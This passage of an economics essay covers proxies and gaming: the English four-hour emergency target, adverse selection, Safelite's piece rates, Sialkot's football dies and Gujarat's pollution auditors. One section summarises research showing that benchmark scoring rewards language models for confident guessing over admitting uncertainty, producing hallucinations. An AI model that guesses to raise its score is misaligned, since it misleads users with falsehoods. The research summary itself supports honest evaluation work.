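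For errors like these, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that keeping a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and goal. Most managers would be satisfied with a correlation of 0.9, but the smallest safe share is then about the top 49%. At 0.99 it is the top 14%, and picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is much less strict for normal errors. With a correlation of 0.99, their approximate formula for that case implies that the proxy remains useful until one is choosing about one option in fifty billion.

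Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They call the effect *benign* if the proxy becomes less informative but the goal keeps rising, *weak* if the goal stops short of its maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls towards its minimum. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the effect is benign even if the two are related.

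They also constructed a strong case, in which large errors are more common where the goal is low. Stricter selection then drives the goal towards zero, which is worse than choosing at random. With a power-law exponent of 3, doubling an already high threshold cuts the average goal to about a quarter of its previous value. An exponent of 4 makes extreme errors rarer but cuts the average goal to about an eighth, because in this example the few extreme errors that remain belong to even worse options.

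Records of compliance could easily have this pattern. An engineer can answer only so many customers in a day, but a short script can open and close thousands of tickets. The engineers who do the least real work may have the most to gain from the script. Rewarding everyone above the median might still do some good, but rewarding only the top performer might reward whoever runs the script. This is a conjecture about help desks. The theorems don't establish how common such errors are, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for empirical research on the question. Both papers also model someone choosing among fixed options, so they leave out people who change their behaviour once they learn what the manager rewards.

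### The four-hour target

England's emergency departments are a well-studied case of a proxy with severe consequences attached. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government later lowered this to 95%. *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the target was a key factor in judging a hospital's overall performance and that managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. The target was therefore a payoff fix, because it changed what managers lost by missing it and left departments to work out how to reach it.

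In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) described the wider system as targets combined with "an element of terror". They argued that it assumed that the measured part of a service can stand for the whole, and that gaming and measurement problems do not matter. Long waits fell at first. But in their BMJ article *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, they warned that when hospitals report meeting a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well. A hospital may have become faster, but it may also have neglected something that nobody measures or altered its records.

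A hospital could easily meet the target for a patient who had waited three hours and fifty minutes by admitting him to a ward, whether or not he needed a bed. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) looked for such responses using bunching, a method that estimates what people would have done without a threshold from the pile-up of cases just inside it. They found that the target cut affected patients' time in the department by 21 minutes, and also led doctors to admit more patients and treat them more intensively.

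On this evidence the target distorted medical decisions, yet Gruber and colleagues also found that it reduced deaths among affected patients by 14%. A summary by the IFS, a British research institute, describes how they tried to separate the effect of shorter waits from that of extra admissions. They compared patients with different diagnoses, and periods when hospitals had more or less ward space for admitting people to meet the target. Deaths fell most where waits fell most, and were unrelated to admissions. The extra admissions therefore look like a wasteful result of gaming, while the shorter waits were a real benefit. Judging the target by admissions alone would have made it look like a failure, while looking only at waiting times would have hidden the gaming. Deaths were a better test than either, partly because they are closer to what hospitals are for.

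The target also seems to have displaced other work, as the two-task model predicts. *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care*, a review of research, reports complaints of "gaming", "cheating" and unreliable data. It also cites a study which found that junior doctors were losing chances to learn because departments were sending patients who needed complex stitches to other specialists. Training takes time, and the four-hour figure doesn't measure its later benefit to patients.

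Strong incentives did not keep hospitals on target indefinitely. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that between 2011/12 and 2015/16 an average of 1.1 million patients a year waited more than four hours, about 400,000 more than the target allowed. By March 2019, when the health service published plans for reform, hospitals nationally had missed even the lower target of 95% in every period since July 2015. Patient numbers rose from 21.5 million in 2011/12 to 22.9 million in 2015/16. Hospitals may no longer have had the capacity to meet the target, in which case threatening managers would achieve little.

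### Why patching the measure repeats the problem

Once people start gaming a measure, the natural response is to add another. The inspector's employer, seeing many visits and no corrected faults, might require her to photograph each site. She would take the photographs but still have no reason to do the follow-up. A new measure helps if it covers the task she has dropped. Otherwise, her employer has to reduce the reward for the task that displaced it.

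One proposal in the 2019 reforms was to measure the average waiting time in emergency departments. Under the four-hour rule, a hospital gains a great deal by getting a patient out after 3 hours 55 minutes instead of 4 hours 5 minutes, but nothing by getting another out after five hours instead of nine. With an average, the four hours saved would count 24 times as much as the ten minutes. Doctors could still shorten the average by admitting patients who don't need a bed.

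Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make this argument about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These programs sometimes produce confident, plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the researchers attribute the persistence of hallucinations partly to the way developers score the programs. A typical test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The other gave partial credit, but could still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a falsehood.

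Researchers have built several tests that penalise falsehoods, which is the obvious fix, but Kalai and colleagues argue that these may not be enough while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. Suppose a developer wants the highest total on ten ordinary tests and one new test, each with 100 questions. On each test, its model has only a 25% chance of answering 20 of the questions correctly. By guessing on those, the model gains 5 points on each ordinary test, or 50 in all. On the new test, which deducts 3 points for each error, it gains 5 points and loses 45. Guessing still raises the total by 10. A larger penalty on the new test could reverse this, but only if the developer gave that test as much weight as the others, and hallucination tests rarely appear on the leaderboards developers use to compare their models.

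Kalai and colleagues propose to change the scoring of the main tests instead. If an error costs L points, answering earns p − L(1 − p) on average, which beats the 0 for abstaining only when

p > L / (1 + L).

With a penalty of 3, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 75%. With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. If all eleven tests in the example deducted 3 points for an error, guessing on the uncertain questions would lose the developer 440 points. The instructions for each question would give the penalty, as they do in some school exams.

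In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) later tested whether the scoring affects which improvements look worthwhile. They gave four models from leading companies 4,326 factual questions and added a simple check, in which the model answers twice and says it doesn't know if the answers disagree. The check reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced the share of correct answers, for example from 71% to 61% in Google's Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 42% in OpenAI's GPT-5. A developer who cared about the usual score would have rejected it. When the instructions stated a penalty of 1 for each error and the scoring applied it, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, and it helped the other two models as well.

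The check is a process fix, and it worked as its designers intended. Under the usual scoring, though, any developer who adopted it would fall behind competitors who didn't, so Kalai and colleagues call the problem one of "evaluation mechanism-design". Their experiment shows which scoring would favour the check, but not whether developers would adopt it.

The new scoring is still a proxy. Someone has to choose the penalty, and the right penalty depends on the use. A wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than a wrong guess about how many people a lift can carry. People who use these programs rarely say how harmful a mistake would be, so a model that does well when the penalty is explicit may do worse in ordinary use. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, and a program that answered "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

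## Adverse selection: who and what gets through a procedure

Measures and bonuses affect who takes part in an organisation as well as what people do there. *Adverse selection* arises when people know something about themselves or their project that the other side does not, and the terms attract the wrong people or projects. An insurer has this problem if most buyers of its burglary insurance know that burglars favour their street, even if they all lock up carefully. If a householder stops locking her windows after buying the insurance, the problem is moral hazard.

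In adverse selection, one party already knows more than the other when they sign the contract. In Holmström's model of hidden effort, the principal and the agent know the same things at that point, which he notes makes the problem one of moral hazard. Auditing what people do after they sign may not help much with adverse selection, because the people the organisation wanted may never have applied.

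### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) explains adverse selection through the example of used cars. After driving a car for a while, its owner has a good idea whether it is sound or a "lemon", American slang for a bad one. Buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price.

Suppose four owners value their cars at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000, and buyers value each car at 20% more than its owner does. Buyers know these values but cannot tell which car is which, so they will pay only what the average car on offer is worth to them.

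| Cars on offer, by value to the owner | Most a buyer will pay | Who withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 | 3,000 | Owner of the 4,000 car |
| 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 | 2,400 | Owner of the 3,000 car |
| 1,000 and 2,000 | 1,800 | Owner of the 2,000 car |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | Nobody |

Only the worst car sells, and its buyer and seller gain 200 between them. If buyers could tell the cars apart, all four would sell, for a total gain of 2,000.

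In Akerlof's own version, there is no trade. Car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and buyers value every car at one and a half times what its owner does. At a price p, owners offer only cars of quality p or less, so the average quality is p/2. That average car is worth 3/2 × p/2 = 3p/4 to a buyer, which is less than p at every price, so nobody buys.

Akerlof used the same reasoning to explain why Americans over 65 had difficulty buying medical insurance. An insurer that raises its premium to cover the higher risk loses its healthiest customers first, which raises the average cost of insuring those who remain. In a 1956 survey, 63% of people aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. These figures fit the theory but don't rule out other explanations, such as older people having less money for premiums.

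Akerlof also applied the idea to dishonesty. When some sellers pass off bad goods as good, the buyers they cheat lose money, and honest sellers may leave the market. He counted the loss of honest sellers' trade as part of the cost of dishonesty.

### Projects, people and incident reports

Organisations face the used-car buyer's problem whenever they treat people as average because they cannot tell them apart. Suppose a finance committee knows that project sponsors usually pad their budgets by a quarter, so it cuts every request by 20%. If two sponsors each need 100, the one who asks for 125 gets 100 and the one who asks for 100 gets 80. Honest sponsors will learn to pad their budgets or stop applying. A more detailed budget template won't change this if the committee still cannot tell padding from need.

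Pay can drive people away in a similar way. Lazear and Shaw's *Personnel Economics* (2007) considers a hedge fund that pays all its traders the same. The best traders will leave for a firm that pays for results, or start their own. Commercial banks can take years to learn whether a loan was a good one, which makes performance expensive to measure, so they tend to pay salaries and judge applicants by interviews, experience and education.

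The evidence that equal pay drives out the best people is less clear than the theory. Lazear and Shaw did not find that high earners were more likely to leave firms with more equal pay. But their data had no measure of ability, and they point out that these firms may already have lost their most able staff.

A procedure can also drive out the people who follow it. After training, a conscientious team lead who refuses to sign for a review she hasn't done loses 6 on each product, while a colleague who signs falsely loses 1. Suppose either would leave if she lost more than 4 per product. Without audits, only the conscientious lead leaves.

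Incident reporting has a similar weakness. Imagine a hospital that compares its wards by the number of incidents they report. A candid ward has 10 incidents and reports them all, while a guarded ward has 20 and reports 4. The hospital will send its inspectors to the candid ward, even though it is safer, and staff there may report less next time. If the hospital then lengthens the form to get better information, the extra work falls only on staff who report. But the same people may report differently under different terms, as pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did in a field experiment.

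### When a hurdle sorts people

Organisations that receive too many poor proposals often make it harder to apply. Whether this helps depends on who finds the new application hard.

Suppose a company funds every project whose sponsor completes an application, and funding is worth 5 to the sponsor. She will apply if she values the time and trouble it takes at less than 5. The company could require a long general form, a working demonstration of the product or a statement of the project's risks.

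| Requirement | Cost to sponsors the company wants | Cost to the others | Who applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long form | 4 | 4 | Everyone |
| Demonstration | 2 | 6 | Only sponsors of good projects |
| Risk statement | 6 | 2 | Only sponsors who copy a template |

The long form costs everyone 4, so every sponsor still gains 1 by applying. A hundred applicants would spend 400 between them and the company would learn nothing about their projects. If the company made the form hard enough to cost everyone 6, nobody would apply.

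The demonstration screens out bad products because a team with a good product can give it at a cost of 2, while a team with a bad one would have to spend 6 to fake it. Teams with good products gain 3 by applying, and the others would lose 1.

The risk statement has the opposite effect. Investigating and documenting real risks costs a candid sponsor 6, so she doesn't apply. A sponsor who copies a template spends 2 and makes a net gain of 3. If managers notice that they are funding poor projects and respond by doubling the number of questions, the costs might rise to 12 and 4, and still only the copiers would apply.

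Write c₁ for the cost to the people the organisation wants and c₂ for the cost to the others. A hurdle separates them completely only if

c₁ < prize < c₂.

A hurdle works only if the prize is worth more than it costs the wanted type to clear the hurdle, and less than it costs the unwanted type. If funding were worth 7 instead of 5, sponsors of bad projects would gain 1 by faking a demonstration at a cost of 6, so a hurdle that works for small grants can fail for large ones.

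Organisations can sometimes make applying cost more for sponsors of bad projects than for sponsors of good ones. Suppose 10% of good projects fail and 60% of bad ones do. If each sponsor has to pay a deposit of 10 and loses it when her project fails, the deposit costs sponsors of good projects 1 on average and sponsors of bad projects 6. An application fee of 4 would cost every sponsor the same. The deposit is a payoff fix, even though it may look like one more line on the application form.

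Economists worked out the theory of such hurdles in the 1970s. Michael Spence studied job applicants who know their own ability better than employers do. If able people find education easier, they can prove their ability by staying in it longer than less able people would find worthwhile, even if they learn nothing useful for the job. This is *signalling*, because the applicants, who have the information, act first. Akerlof had already noted that even a school's best students cannot prove what they can do unless employers can trust the school.

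In *screening*, the side without the information sets the terms. Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz studied insurers that offer a choice of policies. Suppose one policy covers a driver's losses in full, and another costs 60 less but has a deductible of 500. A driver with a 4% chance of an accident expects to pay 20 towards the deductible, so she saves 40 on average by choosing the cheaper policy. A driver with a 20% chance expects to pay 100, so full cover saves him 40 on average. The insurer can tell from their choices which driver is the higher risk.

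A deductible can also give a householder a reason to fit better locks, but here it would sort the drivers even if neither changed how they drove. The drawback is that the safer driver might have preferred full cover at a price that reflected her own risk. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) reports, in its background paper for the economics prize shared by Akerlof, Spence and Stiglitz, that economists have used the laureates' methods to explain many social and economic institutions, especially contracts.

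### What no form can extract

An organisation might skip hurdles and simply ask people for the truth. The *revelation principle*, which Myerson and other theorists developed in the 1970s, sets a limit on what asking can achieve. If a set of rules, however elaborate, produces some outcome when people follow their own interests, an organisation could produce the same outcome by asking them directly for their private information and attaching consequences to their answers. Those consequences must make honesty each person's best choice, as long as the others are honest too.

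Suppose the organisation promises to take each person's answer and act for her under the original, elaborate rules, exactly as someone with that information would have done. If she could gain by lying to the organisation, she could also have gained by acting differently under those rules, so she wasn't following her own interests when she acted under them herself.

It follows that if no permitted set of payoffs makes honesty worthwhile, no form or reporting template will produce honesty. A cleverly worded questionnaire cannot either, because if it worked, a plain question with the right consequences would work too.

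Maskin's energy authority, for example, could keep asking Alice and Bob whether they care mostly about the present or the future, and change only what it does when they disagree. Instead of tossing a coin, it would choose coal if Alice says "present" and Bob says "future", and nuclear power if their answers are reversed.

Suppose Alice and Bob care most about the present. If Bob says so, Alice gets oil by telling the truth and nuclear power by lying, and she prefers oil. If Alice says so, Bob gets oil by telling the truth and coal by lying, and he also prefers oil. Honesty is best for both when they care about the future, too. The authority can now learn the truth by asking a question that was previously useless.

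Sometimes none of the available consequences can make people report honestly. Suppose each factory manager gains 5 if head office funds his project, whether the project is good or bad. If head office asks managers which kind they have and funds the ones reported as good, they all say "good". Head office could pay managers who admit to a bad project. If it pays less than 5, they all still say "good", and if it pays more than 5, they all say "bad", including those with good projects. At exactly 5 they gain the same either way, so they have no reason to be honest.

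Longer questionnaires would fail for the same reason. Managers with bad projects want the same things as managers with good ones, so both would give whichever answers paid best. Head office needs a consequence that depends on the project's actual quality. For example, it could deduct 6 from a manager's bonus if a project he called good turns out to be bad. He would then lose 1 by lying about a bad project. But if only half the bad projects are discovered before managers change jobs, the expected deduction is 3 and he gains 2 by lying. To deter him, the deduction would have to exceed 10, and company rules might not allow that. Theorists have proved that, for some goals, no system of payoffs works.

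The basic version of the revelation principle assumes that lying is as easy as telling the truth. A form that requires evidence can therefore help if the evidence is harder for a liar to produce, as the demonstration was. The principle also assumes that the organisation will use the answers as it promised. A hospital might promise not to blame staff for the mistakes they report, but staff have little reason to be candid if they expect managers to break that promise.

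When staff at Ahlstrom's factories asked which numbers would win them investment, they were in much the same position as the factory manager. Holmström recalls that they were deeply suspicious of a 23-year-old mathematician from headquarters and supplied data slowly and hesitantly. Explaining the form more clearly might only have helped them choose the numbers that would win investment.

After advising the company to abandon the large model, Holmström built small ones that helped individual factories plan. He would run a factory's data through the model, then go back and explain the recommendations and the reasons for them, to find out what he had left out. This had some success, probably partly because a factory gained little by supplying misleading data to a model it used for its own planning, but the models were also simpler and the conversations improved them.

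Holmström also tried to change the incentives in investment planning. He proposed charging factories for the money they borrowed, at a price set at least partly by something like a market. A factory that exaggerated its needs would then have paid for the extra funds. He describes this attempt as a failure and now thinks efforts to bring the market inside a firm are generally misguided.

### Who stayed at Safelite

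A change in pay can raise output by making people work harder or by changing who does the work. The second effect can be large because people in the same job differ widely in productivity. *People, Practices, and Productivity* (Hoffman and Stanton, 2025) describes a study of unionised grocery cashiers who only scanned goods and took payments, and whose pay did not depend on performance. Cashiers at the 90th percentile were 21% more productive than those at the 10th.

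Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, separated the two effects at Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. In 1994 and 1995, its new managers moved installers from hourly wages to a piece rate averaging about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted. The company guaranteed them about $11 an hour, roughly their former wage, so slower installers could carry on much as before while faster ones could earn more.

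Safelite introduced the piece rate gradually, and its computers recorded each installer's work. Lazear had 19 months of data on 3,707 people, many of whom had worked under both systems. After adjusting for month and year, he found that output per installer was 36% higher under the piece rate. When he compared installers with their own earlier output, the gain was 20%.

Lazear estimates that the same people produced 20% more, which accounts for about five-ninths of the total gain. The remaining 16 percentage points came largely from changes in who worked there, though he notes that some of the difference also reflected the order in which the company introduced the scheme. Lazear (2000), the published version of the study, gives the total gain as 44%. The earlier paper reported a difference in logarithms as a percentage, which probably explains most of the gap, since a logarithmic difference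 of 0.36 is a rise of about 43%.

Turnover records support the idea that the piece rate sorted workers. Monthly turnover rose by about a fifth overall, but not among the most productive installers, who had earned nothing extra for their speed under the hourly wage.

Sick leave gives even clearer evidence. Average paid sick hours fell by almost 60% after the switch, but any given installer took virtually the same amount of sick leave as before. The average fell because those who took the most had left and the company had hired people who took less. A manager could easily have concluded, mistakenly, that the piece rate had persuaded people to come to work more often.

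The evidence on new hires is weaker. People hired under the piece rate installed an average of 3.00 units a day, compared with 3.17 for those hired earlier. Lazear argues that the new hires were probably more productive for their level of experience, since installers' output rose quickly with time in the job. But part of that apparent rise may have come from slower installers leaving.

Safelite was also unusually well suited to paying for output. The company could count the windscreens, and most bad installations soon showed up as broken glass. It could make the installer refit the windscreen in his own time and pay for the replacement. Lazear warns that piece rates may be less suitable for managerial and professional jobs, and that his results do not imply that every firm should adopt them.

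*Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants* (Leaver, Ozier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with primary school teachers in Rwanda that separated the effects more cleanly. The researchers randomly chose whether jobs in each local labour market were advertised with performance pay or a fixed wage. After schools had hired the recruits, the researchers unexpectedly randomised the contracts again, so some teachers who had applied for a fixed wage received performance pay, and vice versa. By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by a total of 0.20 standard deviations, of which 0.16 came from greater effort. The remaining fifth or so came from selection, meaning who had applied and stayed, a much smaller share than at Safelite.

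Short trials can miss the gains from selection. Lazear and Shaw point out that if a bank started paying loan officers by commission, the people best at selling loans would need time to move into those jobs. A pilot that gave the new terms only to existing staff for a few months would mostly measure their effort.

Pay can also select for traits that the employer didn't have in mind. *Performance Pay and Multidimensional Sorting* reports a laboratory experiment in which people chose between fixed pay and pay that varied with performance. Output was higher under variable pay, largely because more productive people chose it. But people's choices also varied with their attitude to risk, their opinion of their own ability, and their gender. A firm that introduces a bonus to get more careful work may therefore attract people who are more willing to take risks.

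## Field experiments that changed incentives where procedures had failed

Field experiments can test whether incentives are causing a failure by randomly giving some participants instructions alone and others instructions plus a change in payoffs. One of the clearest examples began as a study of how a money-saving tool would spread. Economists gave the tool to factories and found that hardly any of them used it.

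### The football makers of Sialkot

Factories in Sialkot, Pakistan, make about 30 million footballs a year. Most balls have 20 hexagonal and 12 pentagonal panels, which workers called cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Cutters waste about 8% of a sheet when making hexagons, which fit together without gaps. Because pentagons leave gaps, even experienced cutters waste 20–24% of a sheet with the usual die.

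*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) describes how the researchers developed a better die for cutting pentagons. They first paid a consultant $4,125 to find a cost-saving improvement, but he failed. One of the researchers then saw a machine cutting pentagons in a different pattern in an online video of a Chinese factory, and he and an architect designed a hand-held die to do the same. The new die gets 272 pentagons from a standard sheet, up from about 250, which cuts the cost of a ball by about 1% in an industry where profits average about 8%. Even after paying cutters for extra time, the median firm would save about $413 a month and recover the full cost of the change in 43 days.

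The cutters did not share in this saving. More than 90% of firms paid them by the piece, typically about 1.5 rupees a ball, however much material they used. The new die also slowed them down, because they had to place it more carefully. In later tests, they took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds to cut a sheet, about 27% longer than with the old die. Pentagons take up roughly a third of a cutter's time, so each ball would take him about 9% longer and he would earn about 8% less per hour. A cutter who feared the new die would take twice as long would have expected to lose a quarter of his hourly earnings.

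The owner could easily have compensated the cutters for their lost income. Their wages are about 0.45% of the cost of a ball, so even if cutting pentagons took twice as long, paying for the extra time would add only 0.15%. But the existing piece rate didn't pay for extra time, so cutters would bear the whole loss while the owner kept all of the gain.

In May 2012, Atkin and colleagues gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms, along with a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration. They stayed at each firm until its own cutter had cut 272 pentagons from a single sheet, and no cutter needed more than three sheets to do it. Fifteen months later, only five of the 35 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with the die.

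One firm that had received nothing bought 32 of the dies in those 15 months and eventually used them for all its production, which suggests that they saved money. It was also one of the few firms that did not pay piece rates. Partly because of pressure from an international client, it paid a monthly salary and a performance bonus, so its cutters stood to lose less income from a slower die.

### What the cutters told the owners

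When Atkin and colleagues asked 18 of the firms why they weren't using the die, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling to work with it. Four blamed problems with printing on the pentagons, although a new design for the printing screen costs only about $6. The researchers think the printers, who were also mostly on piece rates, were probably resisting too.

Some cutters misled the owners about what the die could do. One owner told the researchers that it yielded only two to four extra pentagons per sheet, which he thought too few to bother with. The researchers went to the cutting room without him and timed his cutter, who got 279 pentagons from a sheet in about two and a half minutes. The cutter told them privately that he could get 10 to 12 extra, but when the owner came in and asked, he said two to four. The owner then watched him cut a sheet, and he got 275. The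 researchers had already offered this cutter a bonus for demonstrating the die, which may be why he didn't also cut badly on purpose. The firm later adopted the die.

Atkin and colleagues use a model to explain why owners listened to cutters who had an obvious reason to mislead them. In the model, a new die may be useless, may save material but slow the cutter down, or may make him faster. The owner and the cutter both want to reject a useless die and adopt a faster one, and they disagree only about the die that saves material. An owner who can't tell which he has been offered may therefore do best to follow the cutter's advice, even though he will sometimes miss a useful die.

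Sialkot's cutters had largely accepted an earlier new die, which supports this account. In 1994, firms began to replace dies that cut one pentagon at a time with dies that cut two. The change made cutters faster and does not appear to have saved any material. All 14 owners who could recall how quickly they had adopted the new die said within six months, and 23 of 24 owners reported no resistance from cutters.

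### A month's pay for showing the owner

In September 2013, the researchers randomly divided the 31 firms that had received the die and were still in business. They gave 16 firms a reminder about the die and offered another demonstration, which was a process fix. They did the same for the other 15, but also explained to the owner why his workers might be resisting and offered bonuses to one cutter and one printer. The cutter would get $150 and the printer $120, about a month's earnings for each, if they showed the owner within a month that they could use the new technology. For the cutter, this meant getting 272 pentagons from a sheet in three minutes.

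In each group, 13 firms had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 in the bonus group adopted it, while none of the 13 that received only the reminder did. Eight of the 13 in the bonus group had accepted the offer, including all five that adopted the die.

The two bonuses together cost less than the median firm would save in a month, and they left the piece rate unchanged. They made it worthwhile for a cutter to show the owner what the die could do, after which the cutter would have found it hard to keep calling it useless. One cutter turned the bonus down, saying that the owner would never pay him for the extra pentagons and that the money wasn't worth the tensions that would follow.

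With only 26 firms, chance is a concern. If five of them would have adopted the die anyway, a random split into two groups of 13 would have put all five in the bonus group about 2% of the time. Atkin and colleagues' own test accounted for their grouping of similar firms before the draw. None of the nearly 26 million possible draws would have shown a larger effect, and the result was significant at the 1% level. The evidence was weaker about a year after the offer, when one firm in the reminder group had adopted the die. The estimated effect had fallen from 32 percentage points to 27 and was significant only at the 10% level, or just short of that on a stricter count of adopters.

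The payments might also have worked simply by covering some of the cost of changing over. Atkin and colleagues test this by asking what hidden costs would explain the firms' original refusal. Write F for the one-off cost of adopting the die, N for the monthly saving, r for the monthly interest rate and P for the owner's estimate of the chance that the die works. Adoption is worthwhile if

P × N/r > F.

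The median saving was about $149 a month for each cutter. Suppose the owner thinks the die has an even chance of working and he pays interest of 1.87% a month, or about 25% a year, the highest rate any firm reported. The left-hand side is then about $4,000, so he would refuse only if the change cost him more than that, perhaps in attention and disruption. The researchers paid a total of $320, including $50 to the owner for overheads. These payments would change his mind only if his costs were between about $4,000 and $4,320.

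So many firms are unlikely to have fallen within such narrow ranges. When Atkin and colleagues simulated a range of plausible costs, a subsidy of this size raised adoption by 1 to 10 percentage points, as long as owners gave the die at least a 5% chance of working. If owners gave it only a 1% chance, the simulated effect was 24 points, much closer to the 32 points observed in the experiment. The researchers consider such extreme doubt implausible because they had demonstrated the die at each of these firms.

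The researchers also considered whether the second visit merely drew owners' attention to the die. Firms in the other group had received the same reminder, and none adopted the die in the next six months. The money may instead have convinced owners that the researchers believed in their invention. The researchers reply that they had already spent far more than $320 surveying each firm and had never hidden their confidence, but they concede they cannot rule this out.

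These answers leave out the conversation about incentives, which only owners in the bonus group had. An owner who learned why his cutter might disparage the die could have discounted the cutter's advice without any bonus. He could also have raised the cutter's pay, but only one firm later reported changing wages because of the die. The experiment therefore shows the combined effect of the explanation and the bonuses. If the explanation contributed to that effect, the obstacle was still the cutters' incentives, but the remedy might have been even cheaper.

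### Why the owners had not changed the pay

Since compensating the cutters would have cost so little, the owners could have solved the problem themselves. Atkin and colleagues offer two explanations for why they didn't. One is that owners hadn't thought of paying differently for using a die that saved material, just as they hadn't thought of the die itself. The other is that they knew they could change the pay, but didn't think it was worth the risk that workers might demand more money for the next change too, or think the new rates unfair. An owner who thinks useful inventions are rare has little reason to take these risks for one that may not work.

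The researchers favour the second explanation but acknowledge that both predict the same behaviour. When they asked owners directly, six of 18 said workers would come to expect further incentives. The next most common answers were that workers would think the payments unfair and that the owner had not thought of it. Pay in Sialkot also changed slowly in general. Ten of 24 firms left their head cutter's rate unchanged for 13 months, while inflation ran at 8.4% a year. Cutters overwhelmingly felt it wasn't their place to suggest a different way of being paid.

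Researchers who arranged consulting for Indian textile plants concluded that firms often don't know about good practices or their value. The Sialkot owners also lacked information, but partly because the people who had it stood to lose by sharing it.

### Auditors who worked for the polluters

The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat also depended on reports from people who lost by reporting accurately. From 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to commission a yearly audit from a private firm. The auditors measured each plant's pollution in three seasons of the year and reported the results to the regulator.

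*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that had plenty of safeguards on paper. Each audit team needed four members with relevant degrees, and the regulator had to recertify the team every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not work for the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports and close plants that filed no audit report.

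But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported high pollution risked losing the client, and a reputation for leniency could bring more work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though at most plants the measurements should have cost much more than that. Auditors and plants said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator trusted the reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

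Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these incentives at a randomly chosen half of 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts, and the researchers explain why several would probably have done little alone.

| Part of the reform | What it changed for the auditor | Why it might fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment to plants | Leniency no longer won clients | The price could still be too low to pay for measurements |
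| Fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund | Pay no longer depended on pleasing the plant | The auditor could pocket the fee or pass some back to the plant |
| Unannounced rechecks of 20% of readings | A false reading might come to light | A lenient reputation would still win clients |
| Pay for accuracy, in the second year only | Accurate auditors earned more | Without rechecks, nobody could measure accuracy |

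Engineering colleges that never audited these plants did the rechecks. Towards the end of the second year, the researchers had the same colleges recheck plants under the old system as well. Auditors at those plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For fine particles from boiler chimneys, they put 73% of readings in a narrow band just below the limit, where the colleges found only 19%. The colleges found that 59% of the particle readings were over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

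Under the reform, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. But auditors still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

### The same auditor under two sets of rules

The same audit firms reported differently under the reform. Some firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the reform than at a plant under the old system. Because this comparison is within firms, the difference cannot be due to the reform attracting more honest or more competent auditors. Lack of skill cannot explain it either, because the auditors could measure pollution and report it honestly when they had reason to. A more direct test, which compared each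 firm's readings with the rechecks, also suggested an improvement, but it had fewer observations and the researchers could not rule out chance (p = 0.12).

The higher fee complicates this a little because it helped auditors pay for proper measurements, but it did not by itself give them a reason to be honest. Duflo and colleagues estimate that switching from invented readings to real ones cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees per plant, while the fee had risen by only about 21,000. An auditor who took the new fee and kept inventing readings would have been about 21,000 rupees better off than before, while one who took real readings would have been about 5,000 worse off. Auditors also had to expect that they would lose something by being dishonest, such as their place in the scheme.

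The experiment cannot show how much each part of the reform contributed, because the researchers had too few plants to test the parts separately and gave every plant in the reformed group the whole package. Pay for accuracy may have had its own effect. The pollution that auditors reported at these plants declined through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began in the second. But the researchers did not choose at random who received the pay, so something else that changed at the same time could have contributed.

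About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reform, which suggests that plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator to learn how much they polluted. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the researchers found no significant change in air pollution. The size of the overall effect also depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Limiting the influence of the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

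The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants. They improved most because they had much more to fear from an honest report than plants slightly over the limit did. When the regulator found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases. For pollution less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

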